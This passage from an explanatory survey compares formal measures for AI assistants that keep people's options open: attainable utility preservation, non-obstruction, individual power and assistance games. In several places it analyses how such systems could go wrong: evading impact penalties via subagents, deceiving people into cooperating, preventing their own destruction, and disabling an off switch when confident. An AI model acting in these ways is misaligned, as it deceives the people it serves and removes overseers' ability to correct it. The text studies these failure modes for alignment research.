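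In the experiments, no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 completed its task by reaching a target that ended the episode. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1, but the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary reward function. All the auxiliary values fell to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent received $1-\lambda$ for finishing. An agent with $\lambda$ at 0.67 therefore gained 0.33 by finishing, while one with $\lambda$ at 1.2 lost 0.2 and did better by never finishing.

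In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a much larger test called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. The agent had to create or remove certain cells, and its side effects were the changes it made to green cells unrelated to the task. This time the researchers used a single auxiliary reward function. They trained a neural network on footage of random exploration to compress what the agent saw into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward.

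In its best result across the four tasks, AUP caused 28% of the side effects that an ordinary agent did. On the most chaotic task, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward. The other two results were weaker. AUP still caused about three quarters of the side effects on one task, and on the other it caused 63% while earning less reward. The 2019 results suggested that using more auxiliary reward functions would help, but using four or eight made AUP perform worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

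Together, the two papers make a fairly good case that a designer can prevent a lot of damage without knowing the correct objective. They offer much less evidence about cases where objectives compete. Wedging a crate into a corner makes an agent worse at nearly everything, so the damage will show up under almost any auxiliary reward function. Opening the paint menu makes one thing possible and three impossible, so the result depends on which objectives are on the list.

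### Later uses and criticisms

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a way to limit an AI's impact while the wider problem of aligning it with human interests remains unsolved. Later researchers have mostly used AUP as one part of a larger design. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an AI five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, limit impact, and do the task. The fourth objective is a form of AUP that uses the AI's beliefs about the state, so it can work when the AI can't observe everything. The first two objectives protect human control directly, so the design doesn't depend on AUP for that.

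In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers. They also adjust $\lambda$ as the system runs, because AUP offers no principled way to set it.

Another criticism is that an AI could get around such penalties by building a second AI, a loophole Armstrong examines in *Subagents and impact measures*. Turner later proposed using the AI's own main reward as the auxiliary reward function, so that the penalty would target gains in power. A critic replied that this version can't prevent side effects even in principle, because an AI that breaks a vase may be just as able to do its own task as before.

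For an assistant that is supposed to preserve a person's options, AUP's main limitation is that its formula measures what the AI can do and doesn't include what the person can do. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the original idea was for an agent to act while "preserving its ability to do a range of different things". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) instead proposes a measure of how each action affects the person who needs help and what chances it leaves for helping them later.

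The two sets of abilities can easily diverge. If an assistant locks someone in a room and keeps the key, its own attainable utilities may hardly change, so it receives almost no penalty. If it gives the person sole control of their savings, it loses abilities and is penalized. In the two-menu example, an assistant that ordered without consulting the person could keep every auxiliary value intact until it placed the order.

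Turner defends AUP by arguing that it protects people indirectly. He conjectures that an AI with the wrong goals is catastrophic mainly because it gains power for itself at everyone else's expense. If it has no incentive to gain power, people keep most of their abilities, and the AI doesn't need to know who they are or what they want. This argument is reasonable for catastrophes, but it does little for the person in the locked room, because the assistant gained no significant power by locking the door.

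### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a criterion that does refer to people's abilities. An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals $G$ if switching it on leaves the person at least as able to achieve every goal in the set as they would be with it off:

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on})\;\geq\;V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off})\qquad\text{for every }P\in G.$$

Here $P$ scores the possible outcomes, so achievement can be a matter of degree. The term $\text{pol}(P)$ is the plan the person would follow if $P$ were their goal, and $V$ is the score they could expect from it. Attainable utility assumes the best possible plan, but this definition uses the plan the person would actually come up with, so an option they could never find doesn't count.

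Turner illustrates the criterion with a small game. If the AI stays off, the person can choose between donuts and dogs. If the person switches it on, the AI chooses, and it can also choose pancakes. An AI that always chooses pancakes is fine for someone who likes pancakes best, but it obstructs anyone who would rather have a dog. Any other fixed choice obstructs somebody too. The AI can avoid this by leaving the person some control, since the person can act on what they want and the AI can't if it doesn't know what that is. Giving the person money and switching itself off would often work, because money helps with many goals.

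The criterion also deals with manipulation better than empowerment does. If someone who asks an AI for help buying shoes would end up with blue ones whatever they originally wanted, the AI has obstructed nearly every preference they might have had. The brainwashing that Byrnes worried about also fails the criterion, because the comparison holds each original goal fixed, so an AI gets no credit for giving the person a new goal that is easier to achieve.

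Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what people want from a controllable AI, not as a training objective. Nobody knows how to calculate what a person would do for every goal they might have. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later analysed non-obstruction formally alongside its own condition, *shutdown instructability*, and showed that shutdown instructability implies that humans retain their autonomy.

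A critic of the proposal pointed out that requiring no loss on any goal can block good advice. Suppose a person can't yet tell which of two goals they have, and their current plan is excellent for one and poor for the other. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and far better for the second. A strictly non-obstructive AI couldn't mention it, because doing so would slightly reduce what the person achieves on the first goal. Turner suggested allowing a small loss, such as 2%. That would fix this case, but someone would have to decide how much loss to allow.

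The critic's other objection, that the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of what the person would do, is harder to answer. If the AI overestimates their competence, it can satisfy the criterion and still leave them in a situation where one ordinary mistake ruins everything. The comparison with the AI being off can also mislead. As Turner concedes, if another AI were about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that killed everyone first would count as non-obstructive.

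The designer also still has to choose which goals to include. Turner would leave out torture, for example, and notes that switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches one on.

In the two-menu example, whether the assistant obstructs the person depends on what the person could do alone. If they could open either menu without the assistant, then an assistant that opens one and so closes the other obstructs them, and it should leave the choice to them. If they could open neither, the assistant can open either menu without obstructing them, because neither choice leaves them worse off on any goal. Non-obstruction then doesn't rank the two menus. To rank them, the assistant needs a measure that adds up gains across goals, such as Heitzig and Potham's individual power.

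## The case for counting the goals a person could achieve

Individual power measures, in bits, how many goals the person could attain from each of the two menus and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham introduced the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and published a revised version with new derivations in August 2026. They argue that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of goals, although the ability to attain goals is a large part of what people mean by power.

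The assistant takes a list of possible goals and predicts what the person would do if they had each one, rather than guessing which goal they have. The predictions come from a model of human behaviour that can include habits, mistakes and beliefs about what others will do. The assistant's policy stays the same for every goal on the list, because it can't tailor its actions to a goal it doesn't know. It can still respond to what the person does, for instance by opening a door when they knock.

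### Scoring one goal, then all of them

The calculation starts with the person's *capability* for a goal $g$ in a state $s$. This is the chance that they would attain the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

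Here $\gamma$ is the person's discount factor, and the expectation is over the next state $s'$, given how the person would act to pursue $g$. Suppose a job abroad is two steps away and the person's usual application succeeds half the time. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, their capability is $0.9^2 \times 0.5$, or about 0.41. A better application might succeed more often. Attainable utility is calculated as if the person would send that one, but capability includes it only if the model predicts that they would.

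Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in the goal set $\mathcal{G}$:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, if the person can attain either of two goals for certain, the sum is 2 and the score is 1 bit. If they have a 50% chance at each of four goals, each goal adds a quarter, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0 bits.

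In the two-menu example, all eight colours on menu A satisfy the same goal, repainting the flat, and the other three goals are out of reach, so menu A scores $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Menu B makes three goals attainable and scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximises individual power therefore opens menu B, while one that maximises empowerment opens menu A, whose eight colours give 3 bits of empowerment.

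These figures leave out any goal the person has already met. The full definition requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps the score from falling below zero. Adding the goal "leave everything as it is", which the person meets until they choose, would raise the scores to 1 bit and 2 bits without changing their order. Heitzig and Potham drop the requirement in several of their examples, so some of the scores below are negative.

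As with AUP, the result depends on the list of goals. If the list had eight separate colour goals, menu A would score 3 bits and the assistant would open it. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so that nobody needs data on what a particular person might want. They recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and in an appendix they suggest making every state its own goal. This removes the separate list, but the measure then goes back to counting states.

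### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable score should meet. Their axioms for capability allow a family of formulas, and they choose the discounted chance because it is the simplest. For individual power, seven axioms determine the formula except for $\zeta$ and the unit of measurement.

The most important axiom is *neutrality*, which lets the score depend on how attainable the goals are but not on which goals they are. Studying and repainting the flat count equally if the person can attain them equally well. The second axiom is that the score rises smoothly whenever any goal becomes more attainable. The third is that goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. The fourth is that adding an unreachable goal to the list doesn't change the score. These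 four axioms imply that the score comes from a sum with one term per goal.

The remaining axioms determine the form of each term in the sum. *Reliability preference* requires the score to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term must grow faster than the capability itself. *Delay invariance* requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when every capability is discounted by the same factor. Only a power of the capability, $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta$ above 1, meets both conditions and gives unreachable goals a value of zero. In the two-menu example, a delay of three steps at a discount factor of 0.9 would lower both scores by 0.91 bits, so menu B would stay ahead.

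The logarithm comes from the last axiom, which requires the scores for unrelated parts of life to be additive. Someone who can choose among eight colours and, separately, among three dinners has 24 combinations. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, 3 bits plus 1.58 bits.

Neutrality is appealing in an assistant that is supposed to leave judgments about a good life to the person. But it also lets one goal replace another. If the assistant made it impossible for the person to care for a parent and made some new goal equally attainable, menu B would still score 1.58 bits. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in empowerment, and counting goals instead of states doesn't remove it.

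The axiom about equally attainable goals has a similar drawback. Because each goal adds its own term regardless of what else is available, the formula ignores how alike the goals are. Under the formula, someone who can already study law, medicine or history gains as much from a fourth subject as from the chance to take a job instead. A designer can merge similar goals before the calculation, as with the single repainting goal, but the axioms include no rule for when to do so.

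### Why reliable options count for more

If $\zeta$ were 1, a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals would score 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. But Heitzig and Potham think that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses, even though the two coins have four possible results between them. That seems right, because a person who tosses a coin chooses the coin but not the result.

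Their argument for setting $\zeta$ to exactly 2 is symmetry. With eight possible outcomes, each a separate goal, a person who can bring about any of them for certain scores 3 bits whatever $\zeta$ is. If the same outcome happens regardless of what the person does, the score is 0. If chance alone decides, each goal has a one-in-eight probability, and the score is $3(1-\zeta)$ bits. Setting $\zeta$ to 2 makes this −3, as far below zero as the score for full control is above it. But someone who saw no need for this symmetry could reasonably pick 1.5.

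The preference for reliability also affects how an assistant would divide its help. Suppose a person has a capability of 0.8 for getting a job abroad and 0.3 for completing a course of study, and the assistant has time to raise one of them by 0.1. With $\zeta$ at 2, helping with the job adds 0.17 to the sum and helping with the course adds only 0.07, so the assistant helps with the goal that was already easier. It would even take 0.1 away from the course to add 0.1 to the job. A person who wanted to study could reasonably object to this even if the assistant's predictions were correct.

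### When individual power exceeds empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's individual power is at least as large as their empowerment when the person makes a single choice, every possible outcome is its own goal, $\zeta$ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The careless painter, who uses the wrong colour one time in four, illustrates the bound. If each of the eight colours is a separate goal, the person has a 0.75 chance of getting the one they want. These chances sum to $8 \times 0.75 = 6$, so individual power is 2.58 bits, compared with 1.49 bits of empowerment.

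The bound fails when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the painter is perfect but the person ticks the wrong box one time in four. Their chance of getting the colour they want is still 0.75, so their individual power is still 2.58 bits. Empowerment returns to 3 bits, because it measures what someone could achieve if they used the order form as well as possible.

| Who makes the mistakes | Empowerment | Individual power, $\zeta=1$ | Individual power, $\zeta=2$ |
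|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The painter, one time in four | 1.49 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.17 bits |
| The person, one time in four | 3 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.17 bits |

For an assistant, the last row is a good reason to prefer individual power. The person ends up with the wrong colour equally often in both cases, but an assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to redesign a confusing form.

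When $\zeta$ is above 1, the guarantee is weaker. Individual power is at least empowerment minus $\zeta-1$ times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. For the careless painter with $\zeta=2$, this lower bound is just below zero, so the guarantee is of little use.

The two measures also rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 50,000 random one-step situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, and the simulated person made no mistakes. With $\zeta$ at 1, individual power averaged 1.228 bits and empowerment 0.585. The rankings agreed only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and a quantity that rises with individual power. These conditions favoured agreement, because everything the person could control mattered to some goal.

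Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also constructed a case with plenty of such irrelevant control. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. The assistant can either give them a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, or let them pursue the goals and freeze the switches. With the board, the person can flip any one switch or do nothing at each step. Eight choices at each of three steps give 9 bits of empowerment. With the switches frozen, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switchboard and leaves every goal unattainable. Individual power is higher in the second arrangement, where it is 2 bits.

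The example assumes that the list of goals is complete. If the person wanted to flip one of the switches and the designer had left that goal out, the assistant would freeze the board and the score would not drop. A faulty list still does some harm, but less than it would if the assistant inferred a single goal, because the assistant can still preserve the other goals when one is missing.

Mislabelled options separate the measures more clearly. Suppose somebody shuffles the labels on the paint order form so that no label matches its colour, and ticking "green" always produces blue. The person's choice still determines the result, so empowerment stays at 3 bits. But a person who trusts the labels never gets the colour they want, so their capability for every colour goal is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that information about which goal a person is pursuing can stay the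 same while their chance of achieving it falls to zero. If the person works out the new labels, their individual power recovers, provided the assistant's model includes this learning.

### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximises empowerment always prefers a longer menu. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant that maximises individual power stops adding options at some point if people are more likely to choose wrongly from long menus.

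They use a common model of imperfect choice, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to $e^{\beta v}$. Here $v$ is 1 for the option that achieves the person's goal and 0 for every other option. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta=0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfection. With $k$ options, their chance of picking the right one is

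$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

Each extra option adds a goal to the sum but makes every other goal a little harder to attain. Individual power is highest when

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta$ and $\zeta$ both at 2, this comes to 6.4, so the best whole number is six.

| Options on the menu | Chance of choosing the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
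| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

The recommended number of options falls to about two when $\beta$ is 1 and rises to 19 when $\beta$ is 3, so an assistant would need a good estimate of how reliably this person chooses. The number also depends on $\zeta$, the preference for reliability. If $\zeta$ were 1, adding options would always raise the score slightly, however error-prone the person was.

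The model of error is also crude, because it assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting and that the menu's layout makes no difference. People can find a word in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries because the entries are in alphabetical order. An assistant that organised a long menu well might help the person more than one that cut it to six options.

Allowing for human error also narrows the gap between the two menus when the eight colours are separate goals. With $\beta$ at 2, menu A's score falls from 3 bits to 1.08, and menu B's falls from 1.58 to 0.89. Menu A still scores higher, so allowing for error doesn't correct a questionable list of goals.

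### When to ask for confirmation

The assistant also has a reason to check an instruction before carrying it out, because people make mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time they speak. The assistant acts only after an order and a fixed number of confirmations. If the person contradicts themselves, the exchange starts again.

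Let $k$ be the total number of consistent answers that the assistant requires, including the original order. The person's capability for either goal is then

$$C_k=\frac{\gamma^{k}(1-\epsilon)^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^{k}-\epsilon^{k}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the discounted chance of getting everything right in one round, and the denominator allows for repeated attempts. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the results are as follows:

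| Requests for confirmation | Capability for each goal | Chance of ending with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 10% |
| One | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| Two | 0.958 | 0.1% |

The assistant asks once. A second request would prevent almost all the remaining errors, but the added delay slightly outweighs that benefit. The difference is so small that a minor change in the model reverses the result. In the 2025 version, the assistant asked twice because the model did not discount the first round of answers.

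As the person makes more mistakes, the assistant may ask more questions or fewer. At a 1% error rate, the formula has the assistant obey at once, and at 40% it asks twice. At 49%, the assistant stops asking because the person's answers are almost random and further questions would mostly cause delay.

This calculation assumes that the assistant cares only about the person's current power. An assistant that also valued their future power would have another reason to delay irreversible actions, since the person keeps the choice until the assistant acts. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because a person whose orders are never carried out cannot achieve the goal. An assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask, because its calculation leaves out human mistakes.

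### Why the assistant would make commitments

People can use an assistant more effectively if they know how it will respond. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with an assistant that can do task A or task B and a person who has two buttons. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who never presses the wrong one can get either task, for a score of 1 bit. If the assistant always does A, the person can achieve only one goal and the score is 0 bits.

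The assistant could also decide what each button does without telling the person. The buttons would still control the result, so the person's empowerment would be 1 bit, as with labels. But the person would have to guess which button to press, so each goal would have a one-in-two chance of being achieved. The sum would be $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and individual power would be −1 bit. This is lower than the score with no buttons, so the assistant has a reason to explain what the buttons do. If it had only a few buttons for many goals, it would look for the set of behaviours that together served those goals best.

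Heitzig and Potham later proved a more general result for one perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might do anything it has not ruled out. If the assistant can bind itself in advance, it does at least as well by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, because the person can then rely on that plan. In practice, though, an assistant could seldom explain a complicated plan in full.

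With the labelled buttons, the assistant may take the choice away from a person who sometimes presses the wrong one. Suppose the person presses the intended button only 70% of the time. The sum is then $2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.98$, which gives a score just below zero. Doing task A without asking scores zero, so the assistant would do that instead. With $\zeta$ at 2, this happens whenever the person's success rate is below about 71%. Asking for confirmation can prevent it. Under the earlier model, with the same discount factor of 0.99, two requests would raise the score to about 0.55 bits. An assistant that had no time to ask would still decide for the person, even though the person gets what they want more often than not.

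Modelling people's beliefs can also give the assistant a reason to deceive them. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the assistant can get both to cooperate by falsely convincing each that the other won't. This raises their average chance of success to 3/4, from 2/3 when both have accurate beliefs and only one cooperates. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for creating false beliefs, which doesn't follow from the measure itself. The same framework can lead an assistant to withhold dangerous means or prevent its own destruction, because either can preserve people's power later.

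### More than one person

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that helping one person can reduce another's influence. In the simplest version of their rule, Heitzig and Potham therefore add up $2^{-I}$ over everyone affected and have the assistant keep the total low. A person with 0 bits adds 1 to the total, a person with 1 bit adds a half, and a very powerful person adds almost nothing. Taking away someone's last choice between two certain goals raises the total by a half, and no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for it. The rule thus protects the people with the fewest options, unlike the rule for combining one person's goals, which favours the goals that are already easiest.

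### What the results rest on

The results on menus, confirmation and commitments are proofs and calculations about very small models. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of the revised measure to a companion paper. The 2025 paper does include a proof of concept in a gridworld, where a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way. Every open square counted as a possible goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether counting goals leads to better help than counting states.

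Heitzig and Potham also advise against maximising the measure, since it will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, so their assistant chooses higher-scoring actions more often but not always. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach, and warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people or a convenient set of goals. An assistant whose model exaggerated how well people choose would offer too many options and ask for confirmation too rarely, and the mistake would not show up in its own scores.

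## The case for weighting options by what the person probably wants

Under the neutrality axiom of Heitzig and Potham, a goal that almost nobody has adds as much to a person's power as a goal that most people have. The axiom suits an assistant that knows nothing about the person, but assistants usually know something. Someone who has just asked a decorator for a quote probably wants the flat repainted, and an assistant that ignores this will often offer help the person can't use.

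The alternative is to weight each goal by the probability that the person has it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version of this idea, the assistance game.

### How an assistance game works

The person and the assistant receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. It depends on the state $s$, on what the person and the assistant do ($a^H$ and $a^R$), and on $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The assistant starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible $\theta$, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

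$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta).$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the assistant's beliefs before and after the person's action, and $\pi_H$ is its model of how a person with a given $\theta$ behaves. A goal becomes more probable if it makes the person's action more likely. The assistant then follows the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over everything the person might want.

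The assistant helps the person get what they want without adopting their desires as its own. For example, a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should make them coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is 0.5, it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, whereas 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. The robot hedges even though its objective doesn't mention options.

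Suppose that every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and this person's $\theta$ is 0.51. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes they are working efficiently concludes that $\theta$ is above 0.5, or 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward therefore gives the person a reason to teach the robot, even though no rule requires it.

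### Why the assistant keeps options open

In an assistance game, options matter only as a means to reward. They are useful while the assistant is unsure what the person wants and may still find out. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a version of the classic result that waiting for an answer never lowers the expected reward if getting it carries no penalty. The proof assumes that every action available before the question is still available after it. An assistant that has already made an option unavailable gains nothing by learning that the person wanted it.

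Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this reasoning to a person's option of shutting a robot down. The robot has a plan that would be worth $U$ to the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan without consulting anyone, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and let the person decide whether to press the off switch. A perfectly rational person presses it only if $U$ is negative. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is then

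$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

which is the value of deferring to the person minus the value of the robot's best alternative.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 if the robot has understood the person and −20 if it hasn't, and the chance of a misunderstanding is 20%. Acting at once is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$. Deferring is worth $0.8\times10=8$, because the person stops the plan whenever it would do harm. So $\Delta$ is $8-4=4$. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident. The last column is for a person who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

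| Chance that the plan is harmful | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.98 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With a person who never errs, the incentive falls from 4 to 1, then to 0.2, and disappears when the robot is certain. With a person who sometimes errs, the incentive becomes negative once the chance of harm is below about 2.6%, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty will defer only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates the person's preferences from what they communicate. Unless the person is fully rational, this robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

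A robot should sometimes override its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the same calculation applies to any adult who is error-prone according to the robot's model, and the model may be wrong.

In this game, the person's control also has value only as a source of information. It is the robot's only source, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. Individual power, by contrast, falls when someone loses the ability to choose between two goals, even if the assistant would have chosen correctly for them.

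### The two menus again

In the two-menu example, suppose the four candidate goals are equally likely and each is worth 1 to a person who has it. Menu A (the paint) then serves the person with probability 0.25, and menu B (the life paths) with probability 0.75, so if the assistant has to choose immediately, it opens menu B.

Using probabilities avoids a problem with both AUP and individual power, whose results changed when the designer listed the eight colours as separate goals. If there is a 0.25 chance that the person wants to repaint, the eight colour goals share that 0.25, and menu A's figure stays the same. The designer still needs a basis for the 0.25. One who gave eleven separate goals equal probability would start with 8/11 on repainting. But 8/11 is a prediction about what people want, so evidence can show that it is wrong.

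Now the person asks a decorator for a quote. Suppose that people who want to repaint do this 54% of the time, and people with one of the other three goals do it 2% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.25\times0.54}{0.25\times0.54+0.75\times0.02}=0.9.$$

The figures are now 0.9 for menu A and 0.1 for menu B. The assistant opens the paint and closes all three life paths. If its probabilities are accurate, this choice is wrong for one person in ten, who loses the job, the time with the parent or the course.

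Asking first might have prevented that. Suppose a question always reveals the true goal, but the delay and interruption reduce the reward by 15%, to 0.85. Before the decorator's quote, asking is better than opening menu B immediately, which has an expected reward of 0.75, so the assistant has a reason to keep both menus available. After the quote, acting immediately has an expected reward of 0.9, so the assistant doesn't ask. The life paths still matter as much to a person who wants them, but the assistant now thinks it is too unlikely to be helping such a person for the question to be worthwhile.

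The result also depends on treating all four goals as equally important, which an assistance game doesn't require. If caring for a parent were worth 30 to a person with that goal, and each of the others were worth 1, menu B's expected reward would be about 1.07, and the assistant would open it despite being 90% sure about the paint. This is an advantage over counting goals, since people care about some goals far more than others. But the value of 30 is hard to learn, because a person who has never had to choose between a parent and a flat may have done nothing that reveals it.

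### Changes of mind and wide priors

A defender of assistance games can reply that the assistant closed the life paths because its model was too simple. In the original game $\theta$ never changes, so the model cannot represent someone who wants new paint in March and a new career in June. Suppose instead that the person has a 10% chance of reconsidering before the painting is finished, and that all four goals become equally likely again if they do. Opening menu A now is worth $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.25=0.835$. If the assistant can wait until the person has had time to reconsider, and asking then is still worth 0.85, waiting is slightly better.

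Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which a person and an assistant interact many times while the person's preferences change from round to round. They give practical learning methods for both sides whose average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe to be different are the same. The guarantee covers preferences that change on a schedule set before the interaction starts, but they prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences respond to the interaction itself. This restriction is awkward because talking to an assistant may change a person's mind.

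The defender's other answer is to start with a wide prior, one that gives some probability to many different goals. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so an assistant whose prior leaves out the person's goal will not discover it, however clearly the person's behavior points to it. This happened in the simulation by Du and colleagues.

Even a goal on the list can be out of the person's reach if the assistant initially considers it too unlikely. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot is 75% sure they want the tall one. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide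 shape rises only from 25% to 40%, because that move is also correct for the tall shape. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by placing its block at the side. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, no move by the person will produce the wide one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the tall shape and knew how the robot interprets moves would have placed the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot's initial estimate of the goal. Empowerment is meant to protect this kind of control, but here it comes from how the robot interprets the person. The proof covers only games in which every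 goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person.

A wide prior also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot designed to be more uncertain than that is less likely to disable its off switch, but it does less good, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. In the two-menu example, an assistant that never let its probability for repainting rise above 0.6 would keep asking people who had already made their wishes clear.

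### How well inference works now

The earliest assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$, set in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint of the house they are supposed to build, but the assistant can't. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these estimates to search for a good plan.

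A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost reward. With the new method, the assistant built about 26% of the house when working with a simulated builder, and reduced the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant could work out that others were wrong and remove them too.

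The result is impressive, but houses have regular shapes, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest of the design. Some of the help also required little knowledge of the goal, since most houses need a foundation. And a misplaced block is easy to remove, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a wrong guess permanently eliminates an option.

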